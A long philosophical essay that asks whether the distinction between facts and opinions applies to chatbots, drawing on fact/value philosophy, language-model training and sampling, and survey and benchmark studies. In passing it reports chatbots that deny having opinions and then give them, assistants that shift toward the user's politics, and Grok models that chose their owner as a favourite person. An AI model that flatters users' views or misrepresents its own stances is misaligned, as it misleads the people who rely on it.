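# Analysing facts and holding subjective judgements: can the line be drawn for machine reasoning?

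## What the question is and four contrasts it runs together

People usually treat analysing facts and holding opinions as two different activities. Adding up what a company owes is analysis, for example, while thinking the company a disgrace is an opinion. Philosophers have written about this distinction for centuries, as fact and value or as objective and subjective, without agreeing on one meaning for any of the four words. It became a practical matter when companies began to sell chatbots. When asked what they think of a tax or a painting, chatbots often reply that they have no opinions and only analyse information.

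Chatbots give different reasons for presenting their answers as free of opinion. In Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *ChatGPT poems and secrets* (2022), the author asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how it felt about the estate tax. It replied, "I do not have a personal opinion on the estate tax", giving as its reason that an artificial intelligence cannot feel emotions. *Ontologies in Design* (2025) records replies in which Microsoft's Copilot presents its answers as objective and "simply" the result of statistical patterns. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) includes a reply in which Anthropic's Claude stays neutral on abortion because "reasonable people disagree" about it, and offers factual information instead of a stance.

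The disclaimer is based on a missing inner state in one reply and on the mechanical origin of the answer in another. In Claude's reply, it is based on both the lack of an agreed answer and a shift to factual topics. One of these reasons could hold where another fails, so the same disclaimer could be true on one reading and false on another.

The denial is also easy to get round. The Harvard author next asked for a poem about the estate tax and got five stanzas, including the line "So let the wealthy pay their fair share". International Policy Digest's *The Volatile Opinions of ChatGPT and Bard* reports that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, said it was unable to express opinions or beliefs, then answered with a warm yes when asked whether it liked apple pie. Neither result settles much. The poem does not prove the denial false, since a poet can praise a tax she hates, but a chatbot's denial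 does not prove that it has no opinions either.

A factual claim is about how things are, were or will be, and is not itself a verdict that something is good, bad, right or beautiful. An evaluative judgement is such a verdict, and aesthetic judgements are one kind. To hold a judgement is to be committed to it oneself, rather than only to produce, quote or act out a sentence that states it. An opinion is a judgement that someone holds on a matter where informed people can reasonably differ.

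### Three questions to put to a chatbot

The number 391 is not prime, because it equals 17 × 23. A prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. If 391 splits into two smaller factors, one of them must be no larger than its square root, which is a little under 20, so it is enough to try the primes up to 19. Dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 leaves a remainder, but 17 divides 391 exactly.

Suppose a lorry has struck one of a bridge's supports, and an engineer has measured the cracks, tested the steel and worked out what load the bridge can still carry. The city wants a yes or no answer on whether the bridge is safe to reopen.

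Which of two poems is better? Say that both are short, both are about the sea, and an editor has room for one.

### The four contrasts

Most people draw the contrast by subject matter, between questions about how things are and questions about what is good, right or beautiful. Labelling a question does not move it from one group to the other. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes its April 2023 test of ChatGPT, which was told to "consider facts only" and to answer each statement with "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT answered "Support" to the statement that access to abortion should be a woman's right, and "Not support" to the opposite statement. Facts may have informed those answers, but a claim about what should be a right is evaluative even when the model is told to consider only facts.

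Opinions can't be distinguished by their subject matter, though. An astronomer may be convinced that microbes live under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Her claim is either true or false, and it makes no value judgement. But informed people can reasonably disagree about it, so her belief is an opinion about a matter of fact.

Process is another matter. Calculating means following steps that someone could write down beforehand and that give the same result whoever follows them. Judging means weighing considerations when no rule fixes how much each of them counts. It is tempting to lay this contrast over the one between fact and value, with calculation on the side of fact, but the fit is poor. A strong chess player can glance at a position and judge, without working through the moves, that White is winning, and the rules of chess already determine whether she is right. A teacher who adds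 up marks on a fixed scale and writes "good" next to any total above 70 has calculated her way to an evaluative word. (Somebody had to choose the scale, of course, and one may think that the judging went on there.)

Another contrast is one of attitude, between holding the answer one gives and only producing the sentence. A pocket calculator can be programmed to print "this poem is good" whenever someone presses a key. The sentence is evaluative, but the calculator hasn't weighed the poem, and nobody supposes that it is committed to the judgement. People also utter sentences without asserting them. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which models what a speaker may say in various situations, counts reading aloud, teasing and misspeaking as examples.

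Philosophers disagree about how to classify a chatbot's sentences. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the objection that a system without intentions cannot assert anything, because assertion requires an intention. The paper notes that an enthusiast can grant this and call the output "quasi-assertion". Quasi-assertion might still pass on knowledge as assertion does, if that requires only that the sentence reliably depends on the information behind it. The paper also quotes a challenge to explain why an airport loudspeaker announcement would be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) separates meaning from the speaker's attitude altogether. On this view, when Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence can be true without any prior assumption that the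 program means something by it. An engineer could therefore check a chatbot's sentence about the bridge and find it correct without settling whether the chatbot has any attitude towards it.

The remaining contrast is between objectivity, in the sense of having one right answer, and faultless disagreement, in which neither side need be mistaken. Two friends who argue over whether coriander is delicious seem to disagree in this way. Their case does not show that all evaluative questions are like this. If someone claims that it is fine to torture a child for amusement, few listeners will accept that the claim is as free of error as its denial. Some descriptive disputes also look faultless. For example, two people with normal eyesight may disagree about whether a colour chip on the border of blue and green is blue.

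At first sight the contrasts sort the three questions as follows.

| | Is 391 prime? | Is the bridge safe to reopen? | Which poem is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Fact | Looks like fact, but "safe" may also mean that the remaining risk is acceptable | Value |
| Process | Calculation | Calculation of the load, then perhaps a judgement about the risk | Judging |
| Attitude | Depends on who or what answers | Depends on who or what answers | Depends on who or what answers |
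| Objectivity | One right answer | One right answer about the load; less clear about the risk | Apparently faultless disagreement |

The attitude row is the same in every column because attitude depends on who answers a question, not on which question it is. An engineer who signs a report that the bridge is safe commits herself to that claim in a way that her printer does not. A critic's judgement of a poem differs in the same way from the output of the calculator with its one line about poems.

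Even in the arithmetic case, "I have no opinion" is ambiguous. A mathematician judges that 391 is not prime, but this is not an opinion, because informed people cannot reasonably disagree about it. A chatbot's disclaimer might mean only that the question leaves no room for opinion, which is equally true for the mathematician. Or it might mean that the machine holds no judgements about anything, which is a much larger claim.

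### How a language model comes to give an answer

To apply any of this to a chatbot, we need a rough idea of what happens when it answers. Today's chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn an input into an output, and engineers train it to predict text. Lin (2026) briefly describes the steps in *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

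In pretraining, the network receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is tiny. Repeated over an enormous body of text, these adjustments leave the network with an approximation of how human writing continues. The procedure treats statements of fact and expressions of taste alike, training the network to predict the next token after both "The month after May is" and "the better of the two poems is".

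A network that has only been pretrained is poor at conversation. The University of New Mexico has published a side-by-side comparison in which two versions of one small model receive the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants advice. The pretrained version just continues the text, because nothing indicates that the text is half of a conversation. The other version, which behaves like an assistant, has been through post-training, in which developers train the network further on examples of good replies and then on the preferences of people who compare or grade its answers.

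Much of AI assistants' familiar manner, including their appearance of having no opinions, comes from post-training. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, traces phrases such as "it's a debated question" to the instructions companies give the people who write and label training examples, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what ask the AI really means*. The results differ between products. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that, on abortion, Claude declined to take a position in most messages, and that all the audited systems except Google's Gemma shifted towards the user's own politics when they did respond.

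Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that carry the network's knowledge and skills, so a disclaimer learned this way does not simply cover opinions that the network already contains. Separate output filters also exist, and in 2022 the Harvard author guessed that one was behind the refusal to discuss the estate tax. Lin's example, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has both: part of its political censorship sits in filters on the company's servers and part in the weights. For a closed product, an outsider usually cannot tell which is at work. In either case, the developers' choices helped produce the sentence "I have no opinions", and different choices could have produced "I have many opinions" instead. That does not make either sentence false, but it makes both of them weak evidence about the machine.

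The company normally puts a text of its own, the system prompt, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company uses it to supply things like the current date and to encourage certain ways of answering. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared two successive versions and found a ban on reproducing song lyrics and an instruction to avoid the word "genuinely"; he also points out that parts of the prompt remain unpublished. Some instructions concern opinions directly. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reprints an adapted version of Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4.7, under which the model may decline to share political opinions but need not deny having them.

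The network outputs a list of probabilities, and the program has to pick a token from it, which is called sampling, then add the token to the text and run the network again. Suppose that after the words "the better poem is the", the network gives "first" 55 per cent and "second" 45 per cent. A program that always takes the most likely token prints "first" every time, while one that draws in proportion to the probabilities prints "second" nearly half the time. Developers can adjust this without changing the network's weights by setting the temperature *T*, which replaces each probability *p* by *p* to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At *T* = 0.1, the probability of "first" rises from 55 per cent to about 88 per cent.

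A single reply may not represent the model's verdict on the poems, because it is only one sample. Lin insists on distinguishing the distribution a model has learned from the particular samples a user sees. How much this matters depends on the question. Brookings found that ChatGPT named June as the month after May every time, but wrote a different poem about the same famous person at each request. In the Harvard author's trials, the poems were consistently against athlete's foot, but the verdict on J. Edgar Hoover, the long-serving head of the FBI, varied as if by coin toss.

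A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, change from one text to the next. According to UT Austin's *How models are made*, activations begin with words becoming vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the difference between two vectors is a direction that carries meaning. Researchers with access to a model can read its activations while it processes a question. They can also alter the activations and see whether the answer changes, which gives them evidence besides the model's own sentences.

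### What a principled test has to do

Observers have drawn opposite conclusions from similar output. The nonprofit CivAI built a demonstration that puts ethical and political questions to 20 models. Each model was asked ten times to pick a favourite person from a list of four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. Nearly all picked Gandhi, but two recent versions of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, picked Musk every time. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* concludes that AI systems develop opinions of their own. Brookings had earlier got equally definite answers from ChatGPT and concluded that chatbots have no "views" in the human sense. More output of the same kind will not settle the disagreement without a criterion for what counts as an opinion.

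A principled test must meet three requirements. One is that it gets the clear human cases right, including those where a judgement is absent. The astronomer has an opinion about Europa, but an actor who declares on stage that the king is a tyrant need not have one about any king. ChatGPT's reply about the estate tax, which gave the reason that opinions need emotions, has trouble meeting this requirement, because an economist can hold a firm view of that tax and feel nothing about it.

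The test must also apply to machines without assuming the answer. International Policy Digest quotes a dictionary definition of an opinion as something "formed in the mind" and infers that only humans can form one. That conclusion may be true, but it follows only if no machine has a mind, which is a large part of the dispute. It would be just as bad to stipulate that anything that answers like a person also makes judgements as a person does.

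Evidence must also be able to settle whether a given system passes. This rules out defining a held judgement as a private sense of conviction that leaves no trace in speech, conduct or the workings of brain or machine. That definition might correctly describe something, but no one could use it to find out whether a chatbot that prefers the first poem holds that preference. Strictly, the editor could not use it to find out whether her colleague does either.

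## Telling facts from opinions by what a statement says

The easiest way to test a chatbot for opinions is to read what it writes. On this test, a sentence that calls something good, bad, right or beautiful, such as "the second poem is better", is an opinion, and a machine that produces such sentences has opinions. "391 is not prime" doesn't count as one. ChatGPT gave an opinion when it answered "Support" to the statement about abortion, even though Brookings had told it to consider only facts.

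Anyone who can read can apply this test without a theory of minds. But the test assumes that evaluative sentences differ in kind from factual ones, and that this difference makes the evaluative ones opinions. Philosophers have attacked both assumptions.

### Ayer's version and the realist reply

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer held that a sentence states something only if the meanings of its words make it true or false, or if some possible observation would count for or against it. On his view, "391 is not prime" meets the first condition, "the steel in this support has cracked" meets the second, and "stealing is wrong" meets neither. Ayer thought that "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "you stole that money", and that adding "wrongly" is like saying it in a tone of horror. He held that moral and aesthetic words express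 feelings and stir them in others, and that a sentence that does only this is neither true nor false.

If Ayer is right, a machine without feelings that prints "the second poem is better" neither states nor expresses anything. To know whether the sentence conveys an opinion, we would have to look for a feeling behind it, and the test would lose its appeal, which was that we only had to read the sentence. ChatGPT's excuse about the estate tax, that it cannot feel emotions, makes most sense on a theory like Ayer's.

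The theory faces well-known objections. Ayer's criterion of meaning does not seem to pass its own test, since no observation bears on it and it isn't obviously true by definition. He answered that he meant it as a definition, which leaves other people free to use a different one. In the 1960s, the British philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that people also use moral words when they aren't expressing a feeling. A person can accept the sentence "if it is wrong to reopen the bridge, it is wrong to pay someone else to reopen it" without having any feelings about the bridge. If she later decides that reopening it is wrong, she can conclude that paying someone else to do it is wrong too. That reasoning is valid only if "wrong" means the same throughout, so its meaning can't just be the disapproval that a speaker expresses. Ayer's successors have worked hard to answer Geach, but whether they have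 succeeded is disputed.

Moral realists reject this view altogether, because they hold that some evaluative claims are true whatever anyone feels about them, and that people know some of these truths. Critics ask how anyone could know them, since no instrument detects wrongness. Realists often reply that people know which numbers are prime without an instrument. An evaluative claim can be true without following from descriptive claims, so realism is compatible with David Hume's observation that no "ought" follows from an "is". Realists can also accept that in some evaluative disputes, like the one about coriander, neither side is mistaken.

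The test has a problem whoever is right. "Evaluative" describes what a sentence says, while "subjective" means that its truth depends on somebody's attitudes, so it takes an argument to show that an evaluative sentence is subjective. "Torturing a child for amusement is wrong" is clearly evaluative, and the test therefore counts it as an opinion, but informed people cannot reasonably differ about it. The test also fails to identify the astronomer's opinion about microbes on Europa as an opinion.

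### What schools teach and how people sort

The fact/opinion distinction that children learn at school resembles Ayer's but is looser. The philosopher John Corvino criticises it in *The Fact/Opinion Distinction*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine. He finds that people sort examples easily but get stuck when he asks them for the rule. They call "the earth revolves around the sun" a fact and "the earth was created by an omnipotent God" an opinion, and they separate "thousands were killed in Darfur" from "genocide is wrong" in the same way.

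Corvino tries several rules for separating facts from opinions and finds problems with each. A factual claim need not be true, since the claim that there is beer in his refrigerator is factual whether or not there is any. If facts were the uncontroversial statements, it would be a fact for modern Europeans that the earth orbits the sun, but an opinion for medieval ones. Provability also varies with the audience, since an argument for God's existence may convince one person and not another. The teaching websites he consulted were no clearer. One defined an opinion as an expression of someone's belief, which would include the claim about the beer. Another gave "broccoli is good for you" as an example of a fact, although "good for you" is a value judgement.

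Corvino argues that the distinction taught in schools conflates several questions: whether a claim is true, whether somebody believes it, whether anyone can prove it, whether it depends on minds, and whether it describes or evaluates. He suggests calling something a statement of fact if it has objective content and the available evidence supports it well, and a statement of opinion if it lacks either. These definitions handle predictions and claims about God well, and they allow that "genocide is wrong" may be a fact. But they also turn arithmetical errors such as "391 is prime" into statements of opinion, because such errors have objective content but no support. Corvino concedes that his definitions revise ordinary usage, and he would rather drop the distinction and ask people for their reasons.

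In early 2018, the Pew Research Center tested how 5,035 US adults distinguished factual statements from opinions (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*). Pew counted a statement as factual if objective evidence could prove or disprove it, and as an opinion if it rested on the values and beliefs of the person making it. (Courts use a related criterion in defamation cases.) Pew told respondents to disregard whether a factual statement was accurate and whether they agreed with an opinion.

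| Statement, shortened | Pew's category | Called it factual | Called it opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama was born in the US | Factual | 77% | 22% |
| US health costs per person are the developed world's highest | Factual | 76% | 23% |
| ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in 2017 | Factual | 68% | 30% |
| Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid are the largest part of the federal budget | Factual | 57% | 41% |
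| Immigrants in the US illegally have some constitutional rights | Factual | 54% | 44% |
| Abortion should be legal in most cases | Opinion | 18% | 80% |
| A $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy's health | Opinion | 26% | 73% |
| Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient | Opinion | 28% | 71% |
| Democracy is the greatest form of government | Opinion | 29% | 69% |
| Immigrants in the US illegally are a very big problem | Opinion | 31% | 68% |

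Only 26 per cent of respondents classed all five factual statements correctly, and 35 per cent did so for all five opinions. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time, so people were not just guessing, but 28 per cent recognised no more than two of the factual statements. Answers also differed by party. Among Democrats, 89 per cent classed the statement about Obama's birthplace as factual, compared with 63 per cent of Republicans, but 37 per cent of Democrats also mistook the minimum-wage opinion for a factual statement, compared with 17 per cent of Republicans.

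Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, analysed a 2019 survey that repeated Pew's ten statements and added two. They found that 45.7 per cent of respondents did no better than chance. One of the new statements was that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which is false but as checkable as any claim on the list. Only 26 per cent called it a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought the claim was wrong but felt that people are entitled to their opinion. If so, these respondents were using "opinion" partly as a polite word for an error, the kind of confusion Corvino describes.

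Some of the partisan gap arises because people use the question to express agreement or disagreement with a statement. In four experiments with 10,614 respondents in the United States and Israel, reported in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair let some respondents say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before classifying it. The gap between political camps was smaller among them than among respondents who only classified the statement. From this difference, Graham and Yair estimate that answers meant to make a partisan point inflate the gap by about 50 to 60 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in Israel. Accuracy did not improve significantly, though, because some of the partisan answers had been right by luck.

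Pew's answer key is open to argument too. Mettler and Mondak concede that "a significant portion" makes the ISIS statement borderline, but they keep it as factual because ISIS had lost 95 per cent of its territory by the end of 2017. The minimum-wage statement seems similarly borderline as an opinion, because an economist could test much of it against data on jobs and prices once someone had defined a healthy economy.

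### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Health" and "wasteful" are hard to sort, even for careful respondents, because each both describes and evaluates. Calling a government wasteful describes how it spends money and also condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term that Bernard Williams made standard in the 1980s. "Cruel" is the usual example, and "elegant", said of a poem, is another. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "wrong", express a verdict but barely describe the thing being judged.

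The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used thick concepts to argue against any general split between facts and values, most fully in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). A historian may write that a king was cruel, or that the cruelties of his regime provoked rebellions. The second claim is a causal explanation that historians can test against the records, but "cruelties" is still a word of condemnation.

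Defenders of the split answer that "cruel" combines a description, such as "causes deep suffering", with a condemnation that the speaker adds. Putnam replied that nobody can state the description on its own. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but they were not cruel for doing so. Someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person astray, to keep her from ever using her talent, may be cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam argued that a person must be able to take up the point of view from which cruelty is bad to see why the word fits only the second case, and to know how to apply it to new cases.

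Description and evaluation may be separable even if no neutral phrase matches "cruel". The description might be complicated, or English might lack a word for it. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009 that many thick words leave their description partly open. On an analysis of this kind, calling an act cruel means saying that it has certain features, of a general type having to do with suffering, and that these features make it wrong. Evaluation then helps determine which features count, as Putnam said, but the thin word "wrong" still expresses it separately. A person can also follow an evaluation without sharing it. An atheist who grew up in a devout village can predict which jokes her neighbours will call blasphemous, even if she thinks the jokes are harmless. A language model that has learned from enough human writing might likewise apply "cruel" to new cases as people do, but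 this would not show whether it condemns anything.

Putnam seems to me to have the better argument about "cruel", at least for ordinary sorting. Anyone who tries to exclude the surgeon will soon write something like "without good reason", and "good reason" is also evaluative. Elstein and Hurka can accept this, but their analysis does not supply a neutral sentence that a reader could check first and evaluate afterwards.

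The factual and evaluative claims in "safe" are easier to separate. The engineer can say that, under the heaviest load the city allows, the bridge has less than a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in a year. She can defend that number with measurements and calculations, whatever she thinks of the risk. Saying that this risk is low enough for people to drive over the bridge is a separate, evaluative claim. If the city's rules already set a limit on this risk, "safe under the rules" means only that the bridge meets the limit. A chatbot's answer "yes, it is safe" could make any of these claims, so we can't apply the test by subject matter until we know which one it makes.

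### How well machines sort

Programs can do this sorting, up to a point. CheckThat!, a recurring competition for researchers who analyse news and online text, has included a task in which a program labels sentences from news articles as objective or subjective. According to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), that year's English data had 523 objective and 298 subjective sentences for training, and another 222 objective and 240 subjective sentences for checking progress.

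The usual score is F1. For the subjective class, precision *P* is the share of sentences the program labels subjective that are also labelled subjective in the data, and recall *R* is the share of sentences labelled subjective in the data that the program finds. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are high. The competition averages the F1 of the two classes, so a program that gives every sentence the same label scores poorly. Calling all 462 checking sentences subjective would score 0.68 on that class and 0 on the other, for an average of 0.34.

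*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that includes a classifier of this kind, which other researchers had trained on the 2023 competition data. The tool highlights subjective sentences and rates a whole article as objective, somewhat subjective or highly subjective. The classifier's F1 was 0.87 for Turkish, 0.78 for English and 0.74 for German. These scores measure agreement with labels that people assigned, so a classifier with a perfect score would reproduce the annotators' doubtful decisions along with the clear ones. Its ability to spot opinions also doesn't show that it has any, since it can label "the second poem is better" as subjective without preferring either poem.

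In conversation, a language model also has to distinguish facts from people's beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested how well models distinguish fact, belief and knowledge. The journal version covered 24 models and 13,000 questions, and Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives its main figures. The newer models, meaning OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 and later ones, were about 91 per cent accurate at verifying true or false statements. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's own stated belief if it was false than if it was true. For third-person beliefs ("Mary believes that…"), accuracy fell by only 1.6 per cent.

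James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10 per cent". The small drop for Mary suggests that the models could, in some sense, handle the idea of a false belief, and that something else went wrong when the belief was the user's.

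Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, have since found a likely cause. They gave ten models with downloadable weights 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

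In a sample of the models' written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim examined, about 43 per cent checked whether X was true, although the models had not been asked to do this. When the statement was false, answers that included this check were right 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the rest. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48 to 81 per cent, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37 per cent. So the models could often do the task but were answering a different question. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

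### From the sentence to the speaker

Correcting this fault will make a model better at reporting what its user believes, but neither that improvement nor sorting the model's sentences into factual and evaluative ones shows whether the model itself believes anything. The test by subject matter treats people and machines alike, and reading a sentence is usually enough to apply it, except when the sentence contains thick words, which describe and evaluate at once. But the test fails in clear human cases if we use it to decide whether a speaker holds a judgement. An actor who calls the king a tyrant during a play has produced an evaluative sentence, but he need not hold that view himself.

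People also convey opinions without using evaluative words. Suppose the editor's colleague asks what she thought of the first poem, and she says that it rhymes "sea" with "me" four times. He can check this factual claim by counting, but he also now knows what she thinks of the poem. A chatbot could similarly convey an opinion about the estate tax by listing only the facts that favour it. Every sentence would count as factual, but a reader could not tell from the sentences alone whether the selection reflected the machine's own view, the user's request or an accident of training.

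Evaluative wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an opinion. A critic may write "this poem is good" after a week with the poem, and a calculator may print the same words when someone presses a key. A test based on what the statement says gives the same result for both, although only the critic holds an opinion.

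## Whether a value judgement can be derived from facts alone

Many philosophers hold that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. If they are right, a machine that reasons its way to "the second poem is better" must have used at least one evaluative premise, along with any facts. We could then look for that premise and ask whose it is. A chatbot that gave this verdict and said it had only analysed facts would be leaving that premise out of its account.

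The argument fails if facts alone sometimes entail a value judgement. It also doesn't apply to a machine that reaches its verdict without reasoning, such as the calculator, which has no premises, evaluative or otherwise.

### Hume's observation

The supposed gap between facts and values goes back to a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume writes that in every moral system he has encountered, the author begins by proving that God exists or by making remarks about human affairs. At first the author says only what is and is not the case, but then suddenly every sentence contains "ought" or "ought not". Hume thought this change mattered because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the author should explain how it can follow from premises that are entirely different.

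Hume may have meant only that "ought" cannot be derived from "is" by logic alone, or he may have meant that it cannot be derived even with the help of definitions of moral words. Charles Pigden argues for the first, weaker reading in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*. Logic alone doesn't lead from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife" either, because that step also depends on what "bachelor" means. Hume later defined virtue as whatever quality gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and on that definition, facts about what spectators approve of determine which qualities are virtues. A machine could use this definition and a good survey to list the virtues, but someone who rejected the definition could accept all the survey's results and still reject the list.

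### Prior's dilemma

In *The autonomy of ethics*, the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior (1960) cast doubt on even the claim that no value judgement follows logically from facts alone, using examples that need only elementary logic. One begins with the factual sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England". From any sentence P, it follows that "P or Q", whatever Q is, because "P or Q" is true whenever P is. So either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

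If this "either/or" sentence is evaluative, an evaluative conclusion has just followed from a single factual premise, and there is no gap.

If the sentence "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is factual, we can add another factual premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England. (This is false, but a valid argument can have false premises.) Since Q follows from "P or Q" and "not P", the two factual premises entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is clearly evaluative. So whichever way we classify the sentence, an evaluative conclusion follows from factual premises alone.

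Classing the sentence as mixed, rather than as factual or evaluative, avoids the dilemma but weakens the thesis. In *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, Campbell Brown notes that Prior assumes every sentence is either moral or nonmoral, and that without this assumption the dilemma would be a false one. But for Lloyd Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility*, the point of the thesis was that nobody can deduce their way into ethics from anywhere outside it, and mixed sentences would also be outside ethics.

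Some logicians reject the step from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q. Humberstone gives a version of the dilemma that does not use this step, but assumes that the denial of a non-ethical sentence is also non-ethical. Suppose the tea sentence is non-ethical. Its denial is then non-ethical too, and entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. To preserve the gap, we must call that conclusion non-ethical. We must then also call its denial, that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, non-ethical.

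Prior's examples feel like a trick, and Pigden explains why. "Tea-drinking is common in England" also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, although hedgehogs don't appear in the premise. The original argument would be just as valid if it ended with "ought *not* to be shot", or if other words replaced "ought" altogether. Pigden therefore restates the gap as the claim that if the premises of a valid argument contain no "ought", any "ought" in the conclusion can be replaced without making the argument invalid.

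### What a barrier theorem excludes

Another way to preserve the gap between facts and values is to classify sentences by whether their truth depends on what the norms are. Stephen Maitzen discusses Toomas Karmo's proposal that the same sentence can be ethical in some circumstances but not in others. If tea-drinking is common in England, Prior's "either/or" sentence is true whatever people ought to do, but if tea-drinking is rare there, the sentence's truth depends entirely on whether New Zealanders ought to be shot.

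The logician Gillian Russell makes this dependence precise in *How to Prove Hume’s Law* (2022) and develops the approach in her book *Barriers to entailment* (2023). She uses models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. Each model has a set of possible worlds, one of them the actual world, and a record of what is true in each. It also has a non-empty group of "superb" worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that *p*" is true if *p* is true in every superb world. Changing which worlds count as superb, and nothing else, gives a shift of the model. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in a shift of that model. Russell's theorem is as follows:

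A non-normative set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every shift of every model in which the premises are true.

The proof is short. If the exception does not apply, there is a model in which the premises are true and a shift of it in which the conclusion is false. Since the premises are not normative, they are still true in the shifted model, so they do not entail the conclusion.

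For example, the theorem rules out deriving "the editor ought to print this poem" from "this poem has a regular metre". If we choose as superb only worlds in which she prints another poem instead, the conclusion becomes false while the metre stays the same.

Neither half of Prior's dilemma refutes the theorem. The step from "tea-drinking is common" to the "either/or" sentence falls under the exception, because no change of norms can make that sentence false while tea-drinking is common. The two premises in the other half are normative when taken together, because if tea-drinking is not common, the truth of the "either/or" sentence depends on the norms.

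The exception also covers some more serious arguments. If the city cannot possibly reopen the bridge by Monday, then it is not true that it ought to. No possible world has the bridge open by then, so no superb world does either. Peter Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, argues that the claim that the gap has no exceptions is false, because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". In Russell's logic, if 391 is necessarily not prime, then it ought to be that 391 is not prime, though nobody could violate that obligation.

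Non-normative premises stay true in every shift, so this exception applies exactly when the premises entail the conclusion. The theorem can look empty as a result, but we still learn from it what such conclusions are like. Any normative conclusion that facts alone entail would still be true if different possible worlds counted as superb. We therefore cannot use facts alone to decide between two standards that people could actually meet.

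The theorem does not show that value judgements are subjective. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, notes that Russell proves in much the same way that claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, and that nobody takes this to mean that claims about the future lack a truth value. A program that predicts next year's load on the bridge from last year's traffic also needs a premise that goes beyond the past, but that doesn't make its forecast subjective.

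### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from the facts about a promise. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), Jones tells Smith that he hereby promises to pay him five dollars. Searle's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Jones spoke those words.
2. By speaking them, he made a promise.
3. In promising, he took on an obligation to pay.
4. He is therefore under that obligation.
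5. So he ought to pay.

The steps need further premises, for instance that Jones was not acting in a play. Searle insisted that none of these was evaluative. In a passage Teo Grünberg quotes, he described them as "empirical assumptions, tautologies, and descriptions of word usage".

The main objection, which Searle states himself, is that an anthropologist could follow the whole derivation without evaluating anything. She would mean only that Jones did what these people call promising, and that according to them he ought to pay. Every step, including the last, would then be factual. If the last step instead means that Jones really ought to pay, the argument seems to need the premise that people ought to keep their promises. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that this premise is a moral principle, not a fact about how people use words. Searle replied that the anthropologist's version is a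 separate argument, and that his own is valid when its words have their ordinary meaning.

Sikora (1975) objects to an earlier step, denying that facts alone can establish that someone has promised. He agrees that someone who has promised has at least a prima facie obligation, one that other considerations can outweigh.

The objection about the anthropologist seems right to me. Someone who thinks that promising is a bad institution can accept that its rules require Jones to pay and still ask whether he ought to, because Searle's facts establish only what the rules require.

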